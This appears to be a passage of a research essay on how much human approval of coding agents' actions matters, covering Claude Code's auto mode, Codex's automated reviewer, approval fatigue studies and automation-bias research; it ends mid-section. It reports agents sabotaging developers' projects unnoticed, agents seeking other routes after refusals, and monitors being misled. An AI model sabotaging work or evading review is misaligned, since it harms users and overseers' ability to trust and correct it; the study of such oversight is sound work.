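By June 2026, many Claude Code users had turned off many of the approval prompts themselves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some 62% had at some point either used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

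Many of the rules were much broader than they looked. A rule that allows any command beginning with "python" also lets an agent delete files, send data elsewhere or start other programs, because a Python program can do all of these. Anthropic considers such rules essentially the same as allowing everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal Codex users allowed every command that began with "python". One user had pre-approved a command that launches another copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

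Anthropic responded by making automated review, which it calls auto mode, the default. *Auto mode for Claude Code* had introduced it as an optional research preview for customers on the Team plan. It reached the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set another default. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their defaults changed.

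Auto mode's effect on oversight depends on how a user worked before. It removes a human check for users who read every prompt. It may add an automated check for users who had a rule allowing all Python commands, because auto mode ignores such broad rules and sends the commands to its classifier. Users who had chosen bypass mode as their default keep it unless they accept an offer to switch. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

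Anthropic defended the change with tests in which auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that some dangerous commands still get through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers use.

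OpenAI has built a similar reviewer but offers it as an option. By default, Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits its access to files and blocks network access, and asks the user before doing anything outside it. In Auto-review mode, a second agent answers those requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that only the reviewer changes and the sandbox's limits stay the same, so the agent gains autonomy but no extra access. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the process with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without needing approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user. Sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

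"Manual approval" also meant different things at the two companies. In OpenAI's example, manual mode would have sent only about 7% of actions to a person, whereas Claude Code's old default required approval for every file write and shell command. Switching to automated review therefore removes more human checks from Claude Code than from Codex, even though the two features sound almost identical.

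Microsoft still makes manual approval the default for Copilot, the agent in its code editor, Visual Studio Code, though common read-only commands run without a prompt. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists two alternatives: "Assisted permissions", in which a language model judges each action and passes doubtful ones to the user, and "Allow all". Sessions that run in a separate working copy of the project always use "Allow all". In April 2026, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub (2026) announced a preview of Autopilot, which approves the agent's actions automatically and keeps it working until the task is complete. Two months later, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a way for companies to stop their employees from skipping prompts altogether.

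According to Google's *Manage agent permissions*, the company's agent for Android Studio, a tool for writing phone apps, also asks before taking actions that the user hasn't already approved. The user can allow an action once or always. Of the coding agents compared here, only Claude Code uses automated review by default.

### What organisations report

Usage logs come mostly from programmers. Surveys cover other kinds of work, but they record what people believe or are willing to say about their organisations.

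The most dramatic survey figures come from JumpCloud, which sells identity management software and ran the survey itself. Krishna (2026), in *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI*, reports that the share of organisations requiring a person to review high-risk AI actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months, while the share allowing such actions with no human in the loop rose from 11% to 26%. The most common arrangement, at 44%, was automated review afterwards. If each organisation gave only one answer, about 70% of them don't require anyone to approve a high-risk action before it happens.

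Krishna's article gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions. The main worry is that the two rounds may have reached different kinds of organisation, or that respondents may have understood "high-risk" differently. Sample size matters less, because even with 100 respondents in each round, chance alone would rarely produce a fall from 40% to 25%. The article also promotes JumpCloud's report and recommends the kind of access controls that the company sells. JumpCloud has a commercial interest in showing that agents are escaping control, and Anthropic has one in showing that customers can trust them, yet both report that human approval is declining. That agreement gives some support to the direction of JumpCloud's change, but not to its size.

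McKinsey's annual survey is larger and more open about its methods, but it measures how widely organisations use agents rather than how much autonomy they give them. McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said their organisations were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. A company could be in the 40% while requiring approval for everything its agents do.

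The spread of agents still increases the total amount of unsupervised work. Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future with Some Surprises* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that Codex usage grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. If people's habits had stayed the same, the number of actions run without approval would also have grown about fivefold.

Self-reports are most useful for showing official policy and how it is changing, but they are a poor guide to individual settings, partly because many respondents are executives. Of the 1,490 people whom Tinkoff and colleagues asked about their own use of AI at work, 654 were top executives and only 195 were employees without management duties. An executive could honestly report that people approve every risky action even if half the company's programmers have set their agents to run Python unchecked. A single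 answer for a whole company also hides large differences within it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, found that the autonomy they granted varied much more between developers than between kinds of activity. It recommends that teams agree on permissions instead of leaving them to each person's habits.

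## Do people catch a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

A handover removes a person's chance to refuse an action before it takes effect. How much protection is lost depends on how often people refuse dangerous requests, and Claude Code users approve almost every request. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and by August Anthropic was reporting 97%. But when Claude shows users a plan for the work, they reject it 39% of the time.

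### What an approval rate can't show

Anthropic suspects that many users click through the prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but a 97% approval rate doesn't prove it, because most commands a coding agent asks to run are harmless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a user who judges every prompt perfectly approves 99.9% of them, and a user who reads none of them approves 100%.

Suppose a fraction $d$ of requests are dangerous, and a user refuses a fraction $c$ of the dangerous ones and a fraction $f$ of the safe ones (because they would have done the job another way, for instance). The overall refusal rate is $dc+(1-d)f$. When $d$ is tiny, this rate depends mostly on $f$ and barely on the catch rate $c$, which is what matters for safety.

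OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99% of requests in the example from Trębacz and colleagues, but that rate alone does not show that it had stopped checking them.

The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. The refusal rate more than halved in about five months, which could mean users were paying less attention. But better models may also have made fewer bad requests, and the users most likely to refuse may have switched to other modes.

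The 39% rejection rate for plans is better evidence, because it suggests that people do say no when they have something they can judge. But they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. In the survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 54% because it had chosen a poor approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Users can see from a plan whether the agent has understood the task, but the 39% rate doesn't show whether they would notice a dangerous step.

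### The swapped prompt

Measuring the catch rate directly requires showing people requests known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this in 2026 with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

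Only 143 testers refused, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two caught the command, and the rest of the table follows from those:

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
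| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the automated check missed, which is below their average. Using both would therefore have added little safety. Requiring both to approve a command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, an improvement of less than one percentage point.

The catch rate also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, which would explain some of the fall. Still, the late figure is barely above the 3% of all prompts that ordinary Claude Code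 users refuse, so by that stage the danger of a command seems to have made little difference to whether testers approved it.

As a rough estimate, if approval stops 14 of every 100 clearly dangerous commands, removing it without a replacement lets all 100 run instead of 86, an increase of about 16%. Replacing it with a check that blocks 89% would cut the number from 86 to 11. So for commands of this kind, the case for replacing routine approval is much stronger than the case for simply removing it.

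### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. It also says that auto mode lets the agent work for longer stretches, which presumably benefits the company commercially. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% figure is about two percentage points either way, so the sample size isn't a concern, but the experiment's setting is.

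The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the machine. A developer with a year of work on the disk would probably check more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, unlike many real mistakes. It is difficult to say how these biases balance out, but I would guess that real developers do somewhat better on their own code. They would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the automated check.

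The 89% figure has problems too. Anthropic designed auto mode to block destructive commands and then tested it on destructive commands, without publishing a list of them. It also doesn't report how often the check or the testers refused safe commands in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100% and been useless. The closest evidence is from Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, where about 10% of sessions have included at least one block, but it isn't clear how many of those blocks were justified.

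OpenAI's results make the figure more believable, although they are not independent confirmation because OpenAI has the same commercial interest as Anthropic. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far, such as by deleting data or weakening security settings, and approved 99.1% of real requests from OpenAI's own staff. They warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that testers misled it.

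Willison (2026) accepts the comparison with human approval but is more doubtful about Anthropic's separate tests of attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. Willison wants more independent confirmation of those tests.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's second comparison uses real work, which avoids the artificial setting but has other problems. Anthropic took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of seven out of ten meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm at least that severe, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto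 mode. Manual approval did worse at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

Auto mode was still optional that spring, so users chose their mode rather than being assigned one at random. A cautious developer might have kept manual approval for work on live systems and used auto mode for experiments. Manual sessions would then contain more serious accidents simply because they included more dangerous work.

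Counting only flagged sessions can also distort the comparison. Suppose each mode had the same total number of sessions, and 63 sessions in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the share of flagged sessions that did serious harm would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though neither mode was safer. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

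It is also unclear how often users in the "manual" sessions were asked to approve a command. Many had pre-approved some shell commands, so some of the harmful ones may have run without anyone reviewing them. In that case, the 6.3% would fairly reflect how people use manual mode without showing how well careful approval can work. I would treat this comparison as weak support for the experiment. It is evidence against manual approval being far safer in real work than in the test, but selection could explain the whole gap.

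### Tests by other people

The largest outside source of data is a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure, and some of the commands are threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, analyses more than 40,000 plays comprising 409,000 decisions. The average player caught 66% of the threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

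The biggest difference is probably how common the threats were. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the game warned players to expect them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt in a whole session and had no reason to look for it. The games also lasted only about ten decisions, and players lost points for mistakes. Even so, players missed more threats towards the end of a game, though the author notes that either fatigue or the clock running out could explain this.

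People miss more targets when targets are rare, an effect psychologists have studied mostly in tasks like finding weapons in X-rays of luggage or tumours in medical scans. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% when researchers made the target rarer and changed nothing else. People start to demand more evidence before they say a target is there, though they don't become much worse at telling targets from harmless objects. Professional screeners and radiologists show the same pattern as novices. Approving commands isn't visual search, and the lowest target rates in these studies were around 1%, whereas dangerous requests from a coding agent may be much rarer. But the same mechanism fits approval prompts, because after hundreds of harmless ones "approve" is a reasonable guess, and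 it takes something very odd to change a user's mind.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a different kind of user. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Unwanted requests were also common here. Seven of the 18 actions the assistant attempted (39%) went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, which is close to the figure from the game. Yan registered the analysis plan in advance and had no sponsor.

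Not all of that overreach was harmful. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome and 30 of the 34 people in this group allowed. The group blocked the other six actions about 68% of the time. But around a third of the group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

For a second group in Yan's study, a model screened the 18 actions first. It let eight through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants approved 46% of the overreach, so cutting the prompts almost in half didn't make people better at refusing. However, a day of 18 actions is probably too short for much fatigue to set in.

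This group also shows why it matters whether an automated check blocks an action or asks about it. If Yan's model had blocked everything it was unsure of, it would have stopped all seven cases of overreach, but also three of the 11 actions the user needed. Because it asked instead, people could approve those three, but they also approved nearly half of the overreach. Claude Code's auto mode blocks first and usually leaves the agent to find another way, which avoids some of these mistaken approvals.

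A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the overreach. Overall, this group blocked less of it than either of the other groups. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

Developers also miss harmful actions over longer periods. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice during about five hours of work that their agent was sabotaging the project. Among those who had a monitoring program, 56% accepted the harmful code despite the program's warnings.

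### Why attention isn't enough

Players in the game missed a third of the threats even though they knew threats were coming, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. Some prompts don't contain what a person needs to know. Players approved the most frequently missed command 65% of the time. It looked like a routine task, and its real effect appeared only in the log above the prompt. Players missed only 12% of the obviously destructive commands.

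*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same problem in 290 reports about agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that displayed a command but not its effect on the files, which even a careful user might have to guess.

People can also check extensively without checking the right thing. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. They were reviewing finished work rather than approving commands, but people who approve commands may also feel sure without having the evidence they need.

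Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers much more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same, and the difference from the rest was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly.

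People have some sense of which requests need a closer look. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully and 34% said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These are self-reports, and the testers' 13.6% is a reason to doubt them. Still, they are consistent with the game, where players caught the most blatant threats far more often than the subtle ones.

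### Spending attention where it counts

Asking less often is probably the right response to approval fatigue, but it wouldn't achieve much unless the remaining prompts were also more likely to matter. Even early in a session, before fatigue had much time to build up, Anthropic's testers approved five out of six dangerous commands. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, and a filter shows the user only the ten most doubtful, including that one, then one prompt in ten is dangerous. The research on rare targets suggests that people would catch more dangerous requests at that rate. Yan's second group is a reason not to expect too much, although unwanted requests were already common in that study before the model filtered anything.

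OpenAI designs Codex on the principle, set out in *Running Codex safely*, that everyday low-risk actions should go ahead without friction while higher-risk ones stop for review. An undo button or a sandbox can handle many low-risk actions without anyone's attention.

Reversibility is a good test of whether an agent should ask for approval. In Anthropic's sample of actions from its API, 0.8% appeared irreversible. If an agent stopped only for those, it would take more than 6,000 actions before its user saw a fiftieth prompt. The prompt should also describe the action's effect plainly, such as which records will be deleted and whether a backup exists. Salerno and colleagues recommend making reversibility clearer, and warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just have been tired.

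Plans are also worth a person's time because a user can judge whether an agent has understood the job, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that many do. Salerno and colleagues also want tools to distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. An agent that meets a refusal usually looks for another route to the same end, so a user who objects to the end itself needs a way to say so. But approving a plan can't replace approving irreversible steps, because the agent chooses its commands later and may depart from the plan.

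Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that automated checks can't fully replace people. They found that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval while the agent was working, and they take this as a sign that human consent is more reliable than a model's judgment. That inference is weak, because the count reflects what companies had shipped by April 2026, not what the approvals caught, and Anthropic has since changed its default. Their better argument is that a model may lack the information it needs. For example, whether it is safe to delete a project's temporary files depends on how the user works, and a model can't deduce that from a request that doesn't mention it. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this kind of case, because its commands were dangerous whatever the user wanted. Yan likewise cites a test in which automated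 permission systems missed some overreach when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to the human review that Anthropic recommends for high-stakes production changes. An engineer about to change a live payment system knows that the change is coming and what it should do, and isn't approving it amid dozens of routine requests to list files. None of these experiments tested that kind of review, so its catch rate is unknown and could also be low.

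*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that organisations test reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's output. If a reviewer approves nine out of ten planted errors, the approval step probably misses most real errors too, and the organisation can take that into account when deciding whether to remove it. Planting errors may also improve the reviewing. In some experiments reviewed by Caruso and colleagues, people became more willing to report a target after short bursts in which targets were frequent and they received feedback on each answer. The effect lasted after targets became rare again.

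## Why do people trust an agent too much or too little?

When people hand work over to an agent, they can trust it too much and stop checking it while it still makes serious mistakes, or trust it too little and refuse to let it do work that it does better than they do. Psychologists and engineers have studied both errors for decades, though mostly with autopilots, industrial plants and statistical forecasts rather than AI agents.

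*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) calls trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. People who trust a system too much use it where it fails, and people who trust it too little reject it where it would help. Lee and See also consider how closely trust follows differences in reliability. The clerk in the refunds office might trust the refund agent equally on every claim, although it handles late parcels almost perfectly and often misreads photos of damaged goods. The clerk's trust could then be right on average but too low for late parcels and too high for damaged goods.

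Someone who checks an agent's work only occasionally doesn't necessarily trust it too much. Suppose an action goes wrong with probability $p$, a check catches a fraction $c$ of the mistakes, a mistake causes a loss $L$, and a check takes effort $r$, measured in the same units as $L$. Checking every action is worthwhile only if $pcL > r$.

If one refund in a thousand is wrong, and a check catches half the mistakes and takes 50 cents of the clerk's time, checking every refund is worthwhile only if the average mistake costs the shop more than $1,000. A clerk who approves $40 refunds without checking them is therefore behaving sensibly, but the same habit would be careless if the agent could refund a restaurant's $20,000 order.

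### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers use "complacency" for a decline in how closely people monitor a system that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, finds that it occurs when people have several tasks and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. People usually hand work to an agent to free up time for something else, so a developer who only watches one agent gains little from the handover. But a developer who runs three agents while answering email is working under roughly the same conditions as people in the experiments.

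Approval fatigue comes from answering too many prompts, but complacency can set in when there are no prompts at all.

Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own judgment. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI projects for the US Army, gives an example of a commission error in an essay for the Modern War Institute. A cashier scanned a paperback and the screen showed a price of over a thousand dollars. When the customer objected, the cashier shrugged and pointed at the screen.

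Hawkins says that a cashier's job is to report the price, not to question it. A refunds clerk could easily end up in the same position if the manager counts approvals per hour. Hawkins also thinks that people paired with an AI system will rarely know enough to audit its output. If this opinion is right, lack of knowledge is one cause of automation bias, and better concentration wouldn't fix it.

Experiments suggest that giving the task back to the person from time to time reduces complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this effect as well understood and reproduces it in a computer simulation. The clerk could settle 20 of the morning's 200 refunds by hand. This would use up some of the time the agent saves, but keep the clerk in practice for when the agent fails.

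### Losing track of the work

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why a person who only monitors a system is badly placed to take it over. Manual skills decline without practice, and so does knowledge of how a process behaves, because people learn it by acting and seeing the results. An operator also needs to know the plant's current state. People who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to learn it. Someone who takes over after an alarm has to act without that knowledge, and probably in unusual conditions.

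Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the system because it decides faster or better than the staff, the staff can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

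Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too big to control, so Bainbridge argues that automatic systems should fail obviously. An agent can hide a fault this way if it sends a gift voucher when a card payment fails. The customer is satisfied, so the clerk may not learn for weeks that the payment system is broken.

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies. Endsley and Kiris tested part of its argument in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system (a program that gives advice in a specialised field) and then making the system fail. They measured situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next). People with low awareness tended to make slower decisions after the failure, and awareness depended on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause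 of low awareness was the shift from active to passive processing. People took in less when they watched the program decide than when they decided for themselves.

A later meta-analysis, which the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning discuss, combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the analysts ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people did, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1.

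| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve results while it worked and worsen them when it stopped. The correlations show how consistent this pattern was across the experiments, but give little indication of how large the differences were. The analysts ranked one condition above another only if the difference was statistically significant, so a small but reliable drop in performance counted as much as a large one.

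The contrast was sharper in six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also helped choose the action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a takeover, though the second figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments. If the pattern holds for AI agents, users who only allow or refuse an agent's actions may lose track of the work well before anyone removes the approval prompts.

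Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. One of those two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a follow-up to the navigation experiment with 30 participants. Earlier findings on drivers who supervise partly automated cars are also mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some studies did find that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on.

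Jamieson and Skraaning have a more basic objection. They doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones don't. None of the 18 experiments involved an AI agent, so the objection applies here too. The general direction of the results is probably right, but it would be a mistake to use them to predict how badly a particular team would cope.

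*AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentary, applies Bainbridge's argument to office work in which agents do the job and a person monitors them. The comparison works better for monitoring than for taking over, because a developer can usually pause a coding agent and spend an hour reading what it changed, while a pilot can't pause an aircraft in flight. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and causes little loss, which is true of much agent work. Losing track of what an agent has done is most dangerous when it fails halfway through a job that can't wait, such as moving a live database.

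### Why people abandon an algorithm that beats them

Bainbridge also knew of a plant with the opposite problem, where operators on the night shift would turn off the automatic control and run the process by hand unless a manager was there. Bainbridge links this to the operators' skill and status. Later experiments suggest that operators may also do this because people quickly lose confidence in a machine after seeing it make mistakes.

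*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with about 2,400 people. In three, participants predicted how well business students would do, and in the other two they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same kinds of information. Participants chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's predictions or a human's, usually their own but in one experiment someone else's. Before choosing, participants in four of the experiments were shown how the model, the human, both or neither had done on practice cases.

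Human predictions had 15–29% more error than the model's for the students and 90–97% more for the states. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even if they had also seen the human's results. In the group that saw both, 83% had seen the model outperform the human. Seeing the human's larger mistakes didn't significantly reduce the share who bet on the human.

The size of the effect varied. The paper's test statistics give a correlation, $\phi=\sqrt{\chi^2/N}$, between seeing both sets of results and rejecting the model. It was 0.38 in the first experiment and 0.23 when the human was someone other than the participant, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline experiments. In the first airline experiment, the effect was no longer statistically significant when the comparison excluded people who hadn't seen the model outperform the human.

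Some people still rely on an algorithm after seeing it err. The larger airline experiment had 1,036 participants. Among those who thought the model was likelier than they were to make a perfect prediction, 55% of those who had seen its results bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

Dietvorst and colleagues ran that experiment to repeat the smaller one because some of their similar earlier studies had given weaker results. It confirmed the effect, but a successful repeat by the original team is weaker evidence than one by outsiders.

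Part of the reaction may be reasonable. Participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. A clerk who pays the wrong customer will probably be more careful next week, whereas an agent may well repeat the error until someone changes its model or instructions. This difference could justify reacting more strongly to an agent's mistake than to a colleague's, but not betting on the worse forecaster in the experiments.

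People were also more willing to bet on the model against another person than against themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion to an algorithm may be stronger in people whose own judgment it threatens to replace, though they caution that the evidence comes from comparing separate experiments. If they are right, this matters when work is handed to an agent, because the person who approves the agent's work is often the one who used to do it.

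A small amount of control makes people much more willing to use an imperfect model. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, told participants that a model's predictions of students' test scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule half of the predictions.

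People were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its predictions, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In another experiment, 47% of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by 10 percentiles, 71% by five and 68% by two. Those who could make adjustments also made smaller errors on average, because more of them used the model. However, when participants in the airline task could overrule half of the predictions by any amount, they were keener to use the model but no more accurate than people who couldn't change it.

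In these experiments, participants made their choice before seeing the model at work, so the results don't show that control repairs trust after a failure. In a further experiment that comes closer to testing this, participants first made a round of predictions using the model, learned how they had done, and then chose a method for the next round. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had been free to adjust the model were more likely to choose it again. They also reported in an early draft that these people were more tolerant of errors, but the abstract of the published version omits that claim.

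Approval prompts might reassure people in the same way, even if they catch very little. Being able to move a prediction by two percentiles can't do much to correct one that is off by 17, but it was enough to win people over. Participants in Yan's study likewise felt highly in control while they approved many of the actions the assistant should not have taken. A company may find that its staff are more comfortable with an agent when they can refuse its actions. That is useful to know for adoption, but the company still has to check separately whether the refusals stop any mistakes.

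### From careless use to rejection

Suppose the shop's refund agent settles 1,000 requests without a complaint, and the clerk gradually stops opening the files. Then the agent refunds $9,000 for a $90 toaster. The owner hears about the error from the bank, and by the afternoon the staff are doing every refund by hand. The team has gone from using the agent carelessly to rejecting it in a day, although the agent hasn't changed.

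Experiments best support the first part of this explanation, that steady success leads to less checking, at least for people who have other work to do. Usage records show that Claude Code users also approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience, but they can't show that the agent's success was the reason.

Checking less may then lead people to check even less. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use an algorithm when they can't see its errors. A clerk who has stopped opening the files sees fewer errors, so the clerk's trust can keep growing while the agent's error rate stays the same. This loop is an inference, because the researchers decided what participants saw in the experiments, whereas the clerk decides how much to check.

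The idea that trust drops suddenly is also partly an inference. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* saw 10 or 15 practice predictions, many of them visibly wrong, not a thousand good results followed by one disaster. Trust may fall more steeply in that case, because people expect too much of machines to begin with. In the larger airline experiment, participants who had seen no results expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only six correctly. A long run of apparent successes would presumably raise expectations further. But people might instead dismiss a single failure as a fluke, and these experiments don't show which reaction is more common.

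They also don't test whether one person's loss of confidence leads a team to stop using the agent. The survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* even gives evidence against this, because developers who knew of a problem involving agents were less careful when approving actions than those who didn't. But knowing about a problem may affect people much less than losing their own money, and the survey didn't compare the same people before and after a failure.

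Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate an error rate from few events, can show how far the shop's trust *should* fall. After $n$ successes and no failures, the estimated rate is $1/(n+2)$, and a failure on the next task raises it to $2/(n+3)$. With 1,000 successes, the estimate doubles from about 0.1% to about 0.2%, which is still low and could easily be lower than the clerk's own error rate.

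That calculation is valid only if somebody checked the 1,000 successes. The clerk had stopped looking, so some of them may have been mistakes that no customer had a reason to report, such as overpayments. If the shop notices only one in seven wrong refunds, finding one suggests there were about seven. A bigger drop in trust would then be correct, because the clerk's earlier complacency let the other mistakes go unnoticed.

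The error rate doesn't measure how expensive a mistake can be. If everyone had assumed the agent couldn't refund more than a customer paid, the toaster refund shows the owner that it can, and that a single mistake could cost far more than anyone had planned for. Switching the agent off until somebody adds a limit is then sensible, even if it errs only once in a thousand refunds. Doing refunds by hand for good would be harder to defend, unless the clerks make fewer costly mistakes than the agent would with the limit in place. To find out, the owner has to count the clerks' mistakes as well as the agent's.

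## What makes the handover hard for an organisation?

The owner of the refunds shop could switch the agent off and add a limit in an afternoon, because one person controlled the agent, the bank account and the clerks' time. In a large company, different departments control these. The security team issues the passwords, a business unit wants the work done, the technology department maintains the agent, and lawyers deal with the regulator. Removing human approval affects all of them, and they don't share the gains and losses equally.

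### Access that nobody chose for the agent

An agent often has the same access as the employee who starts it. This saves the company from setting up a separate account, but the company granted that access with a person in mind. Employees can usually reach more systems than they need on a given day, and companies tolerate this because employees know roughly what is off limits, work slowly and can lose their jobs.

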